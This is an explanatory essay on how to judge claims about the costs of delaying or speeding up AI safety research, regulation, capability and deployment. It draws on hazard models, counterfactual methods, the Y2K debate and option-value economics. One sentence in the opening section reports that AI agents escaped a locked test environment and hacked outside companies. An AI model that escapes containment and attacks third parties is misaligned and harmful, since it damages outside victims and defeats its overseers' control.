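# The Counterfactual Costs of Delaying or Accelerating AI Safety Research and Regulation

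## What can be delayed, and who says delay is costly

AI safety research is work to make artificial intelligence systems less likely to cause serious harm. It includes testing them, studying their internal workings, and alignment, which means making a system pursue the goals its developers intend. AI regulation is the law and official supervision that apply to companies building and selling these systems. Some researchers, officials and heads of AI companies believe that hesitation over both is raising the chance of a catastrophe, possibly including human extinction. Others believe that caution does more harm, because it postpones cures, growth and knowledge, or lets a rival state take the lead in the technology. Both groups are making counterfactual claims, which are claims about what would have happened otherwise.

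The dispute reached the general public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for six months. Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune that more than 1,100 people had signed, including Elon Musk. The computer scientist Andrew Ng called the idea "terrible", according to Fast Company's *POV*, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, did not sign. No pause followed. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories asked the US government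 to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for an actual slowdown, which he named pacing. Companies would keep training models but improve them slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him, The Indian Express reported. President Trump did not support the proposal, and China's foreign ministry spoke of "fearmongering", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

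### Four things to hurry or hold back

The people in that story did not all have the same kind of delay in mind. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute explained that it wanted to halt only the training of models larger than GPT-4, not other AI research or the use of systems already on the market. At least four activities can be delayed or accelerated: safety research, regulation, capability development (making models more powerful) and deployment (putting a finished model to use, whether by customers or inside the company that built it). Each has its own pace, and speeding one up often slows another.

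Part of the reason is that three of the four run on the same chips. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a single AI laboratory that divides its computing power, or compute, among customers, capability research and safety research, so that whatever one gains the others lose. Suppose a government wants faster safety research and reserves a minimum share of compute for it. If the laboratory takes that share from its customers, deployment slows, but the next, stronger model arrives when it would have anyway.

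Faster deployment can in turn slow capability research. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, has suggested a rule under which at least 70 percent of compute would serve customers and 25 percent would go to published safety research. That would leave at most 5 percent for capability research, compared with the half that the laboratory in Gan's scenario spends without such a rule. The rule would put more AI in customers' hands but severely slow progress on the most capable models.

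Hasty regulation can stop safety research. The crudest pause that Gan considers bans any use of compute to train or improve models and reserves all of it for serving customers, which halts safety research too. A government in a hurry might well choose this version because its inspectors would only need to check that nobody is training anything, not whether work that a company labels "safety" is safety research.

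A plan to delay deployment can include faster capability development. The philosopher Nick Bostrom favours something like this for superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than any human. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) found that under many of the assumptions he tried, the best course was to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This position could be described as either for or against delay, so a cost of "delay" means little until we know which of the four activities is late.

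### Late compared with what?

A counterfactual cost is the difference in outcome between what people did and a stated alternative, called the baseline. Disputes about the cost of caution are very often disputes about the baseline, though the parties seldom say so.

NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) covers a lawsuit that four buyers of AI products filed in September 2026 against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged deal to slow development. The buyers said the deal would also slow improvements to their paid subscriptions. Their baseline is a world in which the companies keep racing and nothing goes wrong. If the baseline were instead a world in which an escaped model does serious damage and governments shut the industry down for two years, the same slowdown might leave subscribers no worse off.

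Gan's baseline is "full speed", the path a laboratory follows with its usual split of compute and no regulation. Compared with this baseline, every safety rule means some lost service for customers. But in his scenario, full speed carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible loss of human control over AI, a figure based on the AI Futures Project's judgement, not on measurement. He reports the lost service and the risk separately, without weighing one against the other. Quoting only the lost service leaves out that the baseline would probably end in disaster.

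Bostrom argues that no "risk-free baseline" exists, though people who want to stop AI sometimes write as though the world without it were safe. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day and that other dangerous technologies are on their way. That figure includes all deaths, so a day's delay would lose 170,000 lives only if superintelligence would prevent every one of those deaths as soon as it arrived, without killing anyone itself. If it prevented only a tenth of them, or took twenty years to reach the poorest countries, the loss from a day's delay would be much smaller.

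### Two ways to be wrong

People who must decide before they know how dangerous AI is can make two errors. They can act on a false alarm and slow AI down needlessly, or they can ignore a true alarm. A Financial Times column, published in The Irish Times as *‘I told you so’ will be too late*, adds an outcome in between, where waiting leads to a terrible but limited disaster that frightens governments into acting, much as the thalidomide disaster led to drug regulation in Britain in the 1960s. Ignoring a true alarm is easier to recognise afterwards than acting on a false one, because a slowdown that prevents a catastrophe looks the same as one that was never needed.

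If slowing down would prevent the catastrophe, it is the better bet whenever *pM* is greater than *F*, where *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *M* is the loss from the catastrophe and *F* is the loss from slowing down. This is the same as *p* being greater than *F*/*M*, so if the catastrophe would be a hundred times as bad as the slowdown, any probability above 1 percent is enough.

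In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace, a researcher who has long argued for slowing AI, calls the stakes of overregulating "minuscule" beside those of underregulating. She also thinks it unlikely that a society which stopped AI would fail to start again for a very long time. Her argument depends on this, since a permanent stop would make *F* enormous. Bostrom in effect disputes her view of the ratio by pointing out that people alive today will die within decades in any case, so they would lose less from the catastrophe, and more from the slowdown, than the word "extinction" suggests.

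All of this supposes that slowing down does prevent the catastrophe. Whether it does depends on where the danger comes from.

### How danger adds up

Gan, like economists who study environmental disasters, treats catastrophe as a hazard, meaning the chance per month that it happens given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time, so a hazard of 0.01 a month gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year. The probability of a catastrophe within a period is 1 − e^(−*H*), where *H* is the cumulative hazard. For the year, this is about 11 percent. It is lower than 12 percent because a catastrophe can happen in a later month only if it did not happen in an earlier one. The gap grows with time. Over ten years at the same rate, the cumulative hazard is 1.2 and the probability is about 70 percent.

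The rate of 0.01 matches a cap that the AI Futures Project has suggested as an example, under which regulators would limit the existential risk that each frontier company may impose to 1 percent a month. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A company exactly at the cap would impose an 11 percent risk over a year. Three such companies would together impose a risk of about 30 percent over the same period, if their hazards add.

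Slowing down affects state hazards and step hazards differently, a distinction that EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state hazard builds up with the time spent in a situation. For example, an asteroid is more likely to strike by 2030 than by 2029 because the period is a year longer. A step hazard comes from moving to a new situation, however long the move takes. In Gan's model of AI, having a risky model in use is a state hazard, since each month gives it another chance to act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger model with unknown properties is a step hazard, and its size depends on how far capability advances, not how fast.

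Suppose, for illustration, that the models in use carry a state hazard of 0.01 a month and that the climb to some higher level of capability carries a total step hazard of 0.2. If the climb takes a year, the cumulative hazard is 0.12 plus 0.2, and the probability of catastrophe is about 27 percent. If it takes two years and nothing else changes, the state hazard doubles to 0.24 and the probability rises to about 36 percent. The extra year reduces the risk only if people use it to make the models safer, removing more than 0.12 of hazard. If the state hazard stayed the same, that would be more than 60 percent of the step hazard. A complete pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues, and the step to higher capability still has to be taken afterward.

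How much risk a delay adds depends on when it begins. Before anyone has built a dangerous AI, the added risk looks tiny. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates that delaying superintelligence by a year would lower the risk from AI by about 1 percent and raise natural existential risk by only 0.0001 percent. Including nuclear war, at about 1 in 1,000 per century, does not change the conclusion. Once risky models are running, however, the models themselves are the state hazard, and a year's delay may add far more risk than it would have before they existed.

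*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) extends this reasoning. It starts from the point that a civilisation that stays forever at a dangerous level of technology will eventually suffer a catastrophe, because any constant hazard adds up without limit. Moving faster through the dangerous levels cuts the time spent at each one and so lowers the total state risk. Running a risky experiment sooner, by contrast, usually makes it neither safer nor more dangerous. The later version (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

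They attach two conditions. The hazard must eventually fall towards zero as technology advances, and all technology, including the protective kind, must speed up together. AI may well fail the second condition. In one of their examples, the dangerous technology accelerates while protective policies and tools keep to their old timetable, and the chance of long-run survival falls to zero. Critics of the AI race fear something similar, with AI capabilities advancing faster than safety research.

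### The two claims and who makes them

The strongest short case against hesitation is that capability is now growing faster than anyone's ability to control it, that nobody may be able to undo a loss of control, and that safety work and rules will be too late to matter if they follow the dangerous step. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. But he thought a pause made little sense in 2023, and in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The AI Futures Project wants to put off superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). One of its researchers, Lifland, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate with China, as he writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Eliezer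 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a global ban. Soares thought even the laboratory employees' request in July was "softpedaling", in remarks reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

The opposing argument is that disease and ageing already kill vast numbers of people, that every month without technology that could prevent these deaths means more of them, and that a slowdown by one country or company would not improve safety because others would carry on. Few people hold all three views. Bostrom argues the first part but leaves room for a short pause. The Trump administration argues the last part. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the Treasury as saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, agrees that China matters but concludes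 that Washington should negotiate a joint freeze. Smaller AI companies object that a freeze would lock in the lead of the largest ones. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, calls the choice between speed and safety a false one. He told a conference, "Run as fast as you can," but Mint's *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown* also reports him saying that a company should stop if its product seems out of control.

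Bostrom has supplied arguments to both camps at different times. His earlier essay *Astronomical Waste* counted the people who might live in the future and argued that preventing extinction is worth far more than speeding up technology, even technology that would save billions of lives. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* treats that essay as the foundation of the case for caution. In 2026 he explicitly counted only people alive now and left the calculation that includes future people for later work.

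## How to test a claim about what would have happened

Nobody can directly test a claim about what would have happened if AI laboratories had stopped training their largest models in 2023, because nobody can observe that world. *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, by the political scientist Jack Levy (2015), argues that scholars can still tell better counterfactual claims from worse ones. Every such claim depends on beliefs about the real world, such as how rivals behave when a competitor stops. People can check those beliefs, but only if whoever makes the claim has stated it fully.

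### What the claim must state

Suppose someone says that the failure to pause in 2023 made a catastrophe more likely. This compares what happened, which is that the laboratories carried on, with a baseline in which there was a pause. The baseline has to specify who pauses, because a halt by OpenAI alone would have been different from the halt by every laboratory that year's open letter called for. It also has to specify how the pause ends. If companies keep buying chips during the pause, they build up a compute overhang, a stock of computing power and methods that allows a sudden jump when training resumes.

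Anyone who claims that a six-month pause would have changed the risk from AI needs to explain what researchers would have learned during the pause that they did not learn otherwise. They also need to specify the outcome, such as extinction or the number of serious accidents, and a date, since a pause might lower the risk up to 2027 and leave the risk up to 2050 unchanged. Finally, they need to say how everyone else would have responded, in China as well as in California.

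In 1996, Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for judging counterfactuals, which Virmajoki (2020) discusses in *Squeezing Water out of Stones*. A good counterfactual clearly specifies what changes and what follows, and the principles connecting the two are consistent with each other and with the change. It alters as few known facts as possible and agrees with well-established theory and statistics. Its principles also have implications that people can test on other cases. Levy treats agreement with statistics and testable implications as part of what makes a theory well established. He adds that the predicted effect should follow soon after the change, and that scholars should compare each counterfactual with a rival one.

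Levy illustrates the need for clarity with the First World War. Archduke Franz Ferdinand could have survived June 1914 because the assassin missed, killed only the archduke's wife, or never tried, and Austria-Hungary might have reacted differently in each case. But each detail added makes the whole story less probable. A typical argument for an AI law has at least five steps: the law passes, companies obey it, rivals follow, researchers use the time, and their results work. If each step is 80 percent likely given the ones before, all five have about a 33 percent chance of holding.

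The proposed 2023 pause is hard to reconcile with the rule about altering few facts. Levy counts an alternative as close to real history if leaders nearly chose it or overlooked it by accident, but not if they thought its disadvantages outweighed its benefits. Neither Altman nor Amodei backed the letter calling for a pause, so a world with one probably also has different company heads, or a government willing to force them, and those differences would have had effects of their own. Virmajoki finds the rule useful but not universal, since imagining a far-fetched change can still reveal a cause. Levy likewise separates the plausibility of a change from the plausibility of its consequences. People who argue about AI often confuse the two, but showing that a pause would never have happened doesn't show that it wouldn't have helped.

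Assumptions can also contradict one another. The economic historian Robert Fogel estimated how the American economy would have developed without railways, and assumed that other technologies, including the car, would have taken their place. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that the technology behind the car would have made railways possible too. Some arguments about AI have the same fault, because they assume both that safety researchers learn mainly from the newest models and that a long halt to new models would give them all they need.

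### Research designs and how they fail

A natural experiment uses an accident of history in place of random assignment. Levy cites Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, who compared successful assassinations of political leaders with attempts that failed. Assassination attempts depend on the state of the country, but their success is largely luck. The countries where attempts failed therefore show roughly what would have happened in the other countries had their leaders survived. Jones and Olken found that successful attempts affected the likelihood of war and of institutional change, while failed ones did not.

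A natural experiment depends on something close to chance having decided which cases received the "treatment." Kocher and Monteiro's *Lines of Demarcation* argues that only historical knowledge of how the treatment was assigned can confirm this, and it sees no reason to rank natural experiments above the historical research they rely on. This matters for studies that compare countries with and without AI rules, because governments do not choose their rules at random.

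Such studies also have to account for spillover, where a rule affects the comparison group too. Suppose two neighbouring countries have 100 AI start-ups each. One passes a strict law, after which it has 90 and its neighbour has 104. Comparing the two suggests that the law left the first country with 14 fewer start-ups than it would otherwise have had. But if the neighbour's extra four moved across the border because of the law, both countries would have had 100 without it. The law then reduced the number of start-ups by ten in the country that passed it, and by only six across both countries.

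Where there is no such accident, researchers compare similar cases, such as two dangerous technologies of which only one got early rules. Ideally the cases differ in only one respect, but in practice there are few cases and many differences, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, concludes that this shortage of cases forces analysts to rely on counterfactual argument. Researchers also need to avoid testing a hypothesis on the case that suggested it. Levy (2008), in *Case Studies*, distinguishes studies that generate a hypothesis from studies that test one. For example, the thalidomide disaster cannot confirm the idea that governments act only after a catastrophe if the idea came from that disaster.

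A structural model is a set of equations for how the parts of a situation affect one another. Researchers change one term, such as the share of compute that goes to safety, and compare the results. Gan's model and simulations of AI progress both work this way. The equations give an answer for any policy, even one without precedent, so it is easy to trust them too much. Gary King and Langche Zeng, whose work Poliscidata summarises, found that many published analyses in political science relied more on modelling assumptions than on the historical record, and that for some important questions the record holds too little information to justify a confident answer. The effect of a two-year halt by every frontier laboratory is surely such a question, since nobody has tried one. A model of a halt can still show which assumptions the conclusion depends on.

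### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal estimate

Researchers can also ask experts, or traders in a prediction market, how likely a catastrophe is if governments adopt a policy and how likely it is if they do not. The difference between the two answers is not a reliable estimate of the policy's effect and can even have the wrong sign.

In an invented example, the danger from AI is equally likely to be high or low. If it is high, the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent without a pause and 20 percent with one. If it is low, those chances are 4 percent and 2 percent. The pause halves the risk either way. But governments pause mostly when they are frightened, so the chance of a pause is 90 percent if the danger is high and 10 percent if it is low.

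A forecaster who knows all this, but not which kind of world we are in, should put the chance of catastrophe at 18 percent if there is a pause (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 2) and at 8 percent if there is none (0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 4). Both forecasts are correct, but a reader who took them as the effect of pausing would wrongly conclude that a pause more than doubles the risk. The forecast is higher with a pause because governments are more likely to pause when the danger is greater. If they decided by tossing a coin, the chance of catastrophe would be 11 percent with a pause and 22 percent without.

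Statisticians write the forecast as P(catastrophe | pause) and the causal quantity as P(catastrophe | do(pause)), where "do" means that someone imposes the pause whatever the circumstances. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, which discusses the proposal to let prediction markets choose government policies, illustrates the difference with vitamin D. People with high levels of it have lower death rates, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives an example in which one fact, whether Kim Jong-un still rules North Korea, affects both who wins an American election and whether the United States suffers a nuclear attack, so the market price does not show what electing a particular candidate would do.

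*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the error persists even if every trader is fully rational, and that such markets will favour harmful policies if adopting them signals that conditions are good. Racing ahead with AI could be one such policy if governments race mainly when they have reason to think the danger is low. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking for separate forecasts at each level of danger, which in the example would give 20 against 40 percent at one level and 2 against 4 percent at the other. This corrects only for common causes that somebody has thought of.

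### What others would have done

Replaceability is the degree to which others would do what one actor refrains from doing. Suppose a leading laboratory would build a model that can do most AI research by itself in month 12, and its closest rival would do so in month 15. If only the leader delays by six months, the rival still reaches the milestone in month 15, so the world reaches it only three months later. The world's delay equals the leader's delay or its lead over the rival, whichever is smaller. If both laboratories delayed by six months, the world would reach the milestone six months later.

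When the leader's margin over its rival is uncertain, using the average margin to estimate the effect of a delay is misleading. Suppose the leader delays from month 12 to month 18, and the rival is equally likely to arrive in month 13 or month 24. The rival's average date is month 18.5, which suggests that the delay would count in full. But the delay moves the world's date by one month if the rival arrives in month 13 and by six months if it arrives in month 24, which is 3.5 months on average.

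The rival's date may also depend on what the leader does. A rival that copies the leader's published methods would slow down too, but one that sees a chance to win might raise more money and arrive in month 14. If the rival arrives first and is less careful than the leader, the world could reach the milestone three months later and in more danger.

Levy uses the term "redirecting counterfactuals" for events that return history to its original course. Many people blame the American escalation in Vietnam on a 1965 Vietcong attack on the base at Pleiku. McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, said that Pleikus were like streetcars, meaning that another such attack would soon have come. Rivals may even respond to a change before it happens. Richard Ned Lebow, another political scientist, argues that if the archduke had lived, Russia's growing power would have forced Germany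 into a defensive strategy by 1917 and made war much less likely. Levy replies that German leaders would have seen this coming and had every reason to fight sooner. Likewise, a government that expects a freeze to lock in its rival's lead may push AI development hardest just before the freeze begins.

An outcome is overdetermined when more than one cause would have produced it alone. Frank Harvey, whose study Levy discusses, examined Al Gore's beliefs, his likely advisers, American intelligence failures, and public opinion, and concluded that a President Gore would probably have invaded Iraq too. Other scholars contest this. In the laboratory example, the milestone is overdetermined by month 15. Removing the rival changes nothing, removing the leader delays the milestone by three months, and removing both delays it until a third laboratory gets there. Testing the laboratories one at a time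 would wrongly suggest that almost nothing could delay the milestone. The Treasury's objection about China is an argument from replaceability. Even if it is right about a pause by American companies alone, it does not count against a joint freeze that both countries keep.

### When the disaster does not come

A repair programme that works can look unnecessary afterwards, as a slowdown can. The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, arose because many programs stored years as two digits, so computers might read 2000 as 1900. Estimates of the worldwide cost of preparing range from about US$300 billion (The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax, here comes a history lesson*) to as much as US$500 billion (economist John Quiggin's *The Y2K scare*, 2004). When 1 January 2000 passed without serious trouble, "everyone claimed victory", as Quiggin later put it.

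Quiggin concluded that most Y2K spending was wasted. Italy, whose official Y2K body first met in February 1999, repaired only critical systems, and Eastern Europe did almost nothing, yet neither had serious failures. He also cites a forecast made beforehand by the consultancy Gartner, which expected 35 percent of failures to occur during 1999, implying about twice as many from 1 January 2000 onward. Since nobody had reported failures of critical systems in 1999, Quiggin argues, the best estimate for 2000 was also zero. A cheaper policy, "fix on failure", would have been enough for most systems.

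Martyn Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, reaches the opposite conclusion, citing faults that companies found in tests. When Chrysler set a plant's clocks to 31 December 1999, the security system let nobody in or out. Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 10 percent used dates, and 4 percent of those had faults. That is only about three controllers, but Kraft would have had to stop any process whose controller failed. Thomas also mentions an Australian aluminium plant that shut down on the last day of 1996, though the cause was a leap-year error. Both men had a stake in the answer, because Thomas had led Deloitte's Y2K consulting and Quiggin had been publishing sceptical articles since 1998.

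The comparison between countries' Y2K outcomes is weaker evidence than it looks. According to The CFO's *Y2K aftermath*, Russia and Eastern Europe depended less on technology and were more used to coping when it failed. An article in The Conversation, reprinted by Down To Earth, argues that the comparison also ignores software patches. If a patch written in America also protected computers in Moscow, Russia got much of the benefit of American repairs without paying for them.

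Quiggin and Thomas also seem to use different baselines. Compared with no repairs at all, the programme probably prevented real disruption, as Chrysler's test suggests. Compared with repairing critical systems and fixing the rest when they broke, which is closer to what Italy did, much of the spending achieved little. IT World Canada reported that the research firm IDC put the excess at about US$70 billion, less than a quarter of even the lower estimate of the total. No government settled the matter. Quiggin notes that Australia's 17-page report on its programme did not attempt to compare costs and benefits. The most useful evidence was a record of what went wrong before anyone fixed it, like the one Chrysler gathered. A laboratory or regulator that wants credit for preventing an AI disaster will need similar records of what a model did in tests before safeguards were added.

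### Effects nobody can foresee

A claim can pass all these tests and still cover only the next few years, while the effects of the act go on for centuries. *Cluelessness* (2016), by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, starts with someone who helps an old lady across the road. This slightly changes the timing of other people's journeys, and therefore which children some of them conceive and what all their descendants do. These distant effects will almost certainly outweigh the help itself. Greaves thinks this should not trouble anyone deciding whether to help, because for every story in which helping leads to a future dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does, so the distant effects cancel out in the expected value.

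She thinks a different case, complex cluelessness, is a real problem. In this case, people have specific reasons to expect one option to have better distant effects, other specific reasons to expect worse ones, and no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. Saving children's lives probably changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so calling the chances 50-50 would be arbitrary. She says large government decisions have the same structure. A national pause on AI seems to fit, since it might give safety research time to succeed or might let a worse government gain lasting power.

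Greaves explores the idea that people in this position should hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. If a pause is best under some of those probabilities and worst under others, there may be no fact about whether it is the right choice. She also takes seriously the simpler view that people should act on their best estimate. After all, they choose careers and decide whether to have children under similar uncertainty, mostly without paralysis.

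One reply is to ignore the effects that make the comparison unclear. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) compares a bednet donation worth 10 units to a child with a donation worth 1 unit that grants a sick child's wish. The future is worth −100 units if resources run out and 50 if they do not. The chance of running out is 30 percent with the wish and somewhere between 30 and 80 percent with the bednets. The expected total is 6 for the wish and anything from −60 to 15 for the bednets, so neither is clearly better. Bracketing sets future people aside and compares 10 with 1, which favors the bednets. Applied to an AI pause, it would probably count only people alive now, the same group Bostrom chose to count.

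The main objection is that bracketing can rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, so someone who follows it might lose value through a series of trades. Kollin and colleagues propose a version for sequences of choices that avoids this. Another reply, in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, is to treat the estimates as fragile and do the research that would change them.

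The argument is still open. In August 2026, an essay competition invited criticism of a newer version of it, set out in Anthony DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* (2026), and drew 76 entries. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that the entries did not significantly change the judges' minds, though two of the three judges, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, were also co-authors of the bracketing paper. Clifton's comments gave an AI example in which staying at a fairly responsible laboratory might be the best choice on one reasonable set of probabilities and a terrible one on another, which would favour leaving to campaign for a pause. Cluelessness is a much weaker objection to claims about the near future, such as the number of serious AI accidents by 2030.

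### Questions to put to any such claim

- Which activity slows down or speeds up, and at which companies or in which countries?
- What is the alternative, how does it end, and did anyone come close to choosing it?
- By what steps does the change produce the outcome, and how likely is each step?
- What exactly is the outcome, and by what date?
- What would rivals do in response, including before the change takes effect?
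- Would something else have produced the same outcome, and would it still do so if several actors changed course together?
- If the evidence is a forecast or a comparison, did the danger itself bring on the policy?
- If nothing bad happened, what did anyone record beforehand that would distinguish a prevented disaster from a false alarm?

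## Models of waiting in order to learn

Delay has value if people learn more in the meantime. Economists first worked out how much in the 1970s, in studies of land and roads. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. The planners could spare the forests and still build the road later, but they could not undo felling them. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the same kind of choice for the development of natural areas.

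Planners often replace each unknown with its average value and compare the totals. Arrow, Fisher and Henry found that this method leads to too many irreversible projects, even if the planner does not mind risk, because it ignores the chance to learn something while waiting and act on it. The value of that chance is called the option value of waiting, or "quasi-option value" in environmental economics, where "option value" means something else. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) reports a laboratory experiment in which people who expected more information later committed themselves less, as Henry's theory predicts.

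Waiting has option value only if the outcome is uncertain, the act is hard to undo and new information will arrive. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* notes that waiting gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty. An irreversible act can still be right. Fisher and Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) stresses that irreversibility only lowers the benefit of acting, which may still exceed the cost.

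The original proofs cover all-or-nothing choices and benefits that grow in proportion to scale. Later theorists found apparent exceptions, in which the prospect of learning justifies a bigger first step. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002), Narain, Hanemann and Fisher argued that one well-known exception disappears under a better definition of flexibility, and that the two real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice.

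### A two-period example

Suppose a technology yields 10 per period for two periods. It has a 0.1 probability of being dangerous, in which case adopting it does irreversible damage of 150. Adopting it now is worth 20 − 15 = 5 on average. Waiting one period gives up the first 10, but if people learn in that time whether the technology is dangerous, they will adopt it only if it is safe. That is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average, so waiting is better.

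If the truth can be learned only through use, someone who waited knows no more in the second period than in the first. They would expect a yield of 10 and damage of 15, so they would never adopt, and waiting is worth 0. Adopting now is worth 5 more than waiting.

Fisher and Hanemann call these two situations independent and dependent learning. Oil companies learn whether there is oil off the California coast by drilling for it, which is dependent learning. Biologists can study the medicinal value of wild plants without anyone clearing the land, which is independent learning. Fisher and Hanemann think most environmental decisions involve independent learning. In the example, an official who forgot that independent learning was possible would value waiting at 0 instead of 9. Fisher and Hanemann describe option value as a tax on acting now, here 9, that would lead such an official to the right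 choice.

Safety tests fall between these extremes because they can miss dangers. Suppose researchers spend the first period on tests that pass every safe technology but catch a dangerous one only half the time. A dangerous technology then slips through with probability 0.05, causing a net loss of 140 (damage of 150 less a yield of 10). Waiting is now worth 9 − 7 = 2, which is less than adopting at once. Waiting is the better choice only if the tests catch more than about 71 percent of dangerous technologies.

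A small trial may be better than either. Suppose one-tenth of the economy adopts the technology, any damage is one-tenth as large, and the trial reveals whether the technology is safe. In the first period, the trial yields 1 and does expected damage of 1.5. In the second, full adoption yields 10 if the technology is safe, and the trial continues to yield 1 if the technology is unsafe. The total is 1 − 1.5 + 9 + 0.1 = 8.6, almost as good as learning the truth for free. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models companies adopting AI, similarly finds that greater uncertainty can favour either a limited pilot or delay.

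This depends on the damage being proportional to the scale of the trial. A single copy of an AI system that escapes human control might do all the damage by itself. If the trial risks the full 150, its total value is 1 − 15 + 10 = −4, which is worse than doing nothing.

### If time alone reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each sector of an economy can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, and if this disaster happens, some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. They assume that this learning happens at the same speed however many sectors use the technology.

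A sector should switch to the new technology once the extra output from switching this year exceeds *μ* × *λ* × *η* × *L*. Here *μ* is the probability that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would strike if so, *η* is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and *L* is the total discounted loss over all later years from being stuck. As years pass without a disaster, *μ* falls and the advantage of the new technology grows, so the safest sectors switch first and the others follow. Adoption begins slowly and speeds up later.

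In their numerical example, the disaster initially has a 20 percent probability and would take 20 years on average to arrive. Under their formula, the probability falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3 percent after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8 percent.

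In the model, a more promising technology deserves a longer delay only if the damage exceeds what the technology produces. If the damage is smaller, faster growth calls for faster adoption. The case for a longer delay also depends on the damage lasting forever and growing as fast as the technology. In the worst-hit sector, annual damage exceeds annual output by four times that output. At a 4 percent discount rate, this permanent loss is worth about 286 years of output if the technology grows at 2.6 percent, and 2,000 years if it grows at 3.8 percent. If people could repair the damage within a few decades, the loss would be far smaller. The model also breaks down if growth exceeds the discount rate, so it cannot cover the much faster growth that some people expect from AI. Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution in interpreting their conclusions.

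Their argument for regulation is less fragile. Companies adopt the new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage, and sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. For instance, AI-made disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A government could correct this with a different tax for each sector. If that is impractical, it could keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until its use in other sectors has shown that it is fairly safe.

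### If only use reveals the danger

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) instead assumes that learning depends on adoption. In its two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology, so a government learns nothing if it allows no adoption and everything by the second period if it allows full adoption.

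If adoption is reversible, the chance to learn is a reason to adopt sooner, even for a government that expects the technology to do more harm than good at first. Suppose a technology yields a benefit of 10 in each of two equally weighted periods and, if it is harmful, causes damage of 150 in each. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below 6.7 percent. If the government can learn from the first period whether the technology is harmful and stop if it is, that threshold rises to 12.5 percent.

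If adoption is irreversible, how the prospect of learning should affect adoption depends on what the government expected beforehand. An optimistic government should hold back somewhat to see how things go, while a pessimistic one may do better to allow some adoption in order to learn. Gans also tries Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption, which he calls lab learning. Under that assumption, the prospect of learning never speeds up adoption, and it slows an optimistic government down if adoption is irreversible.

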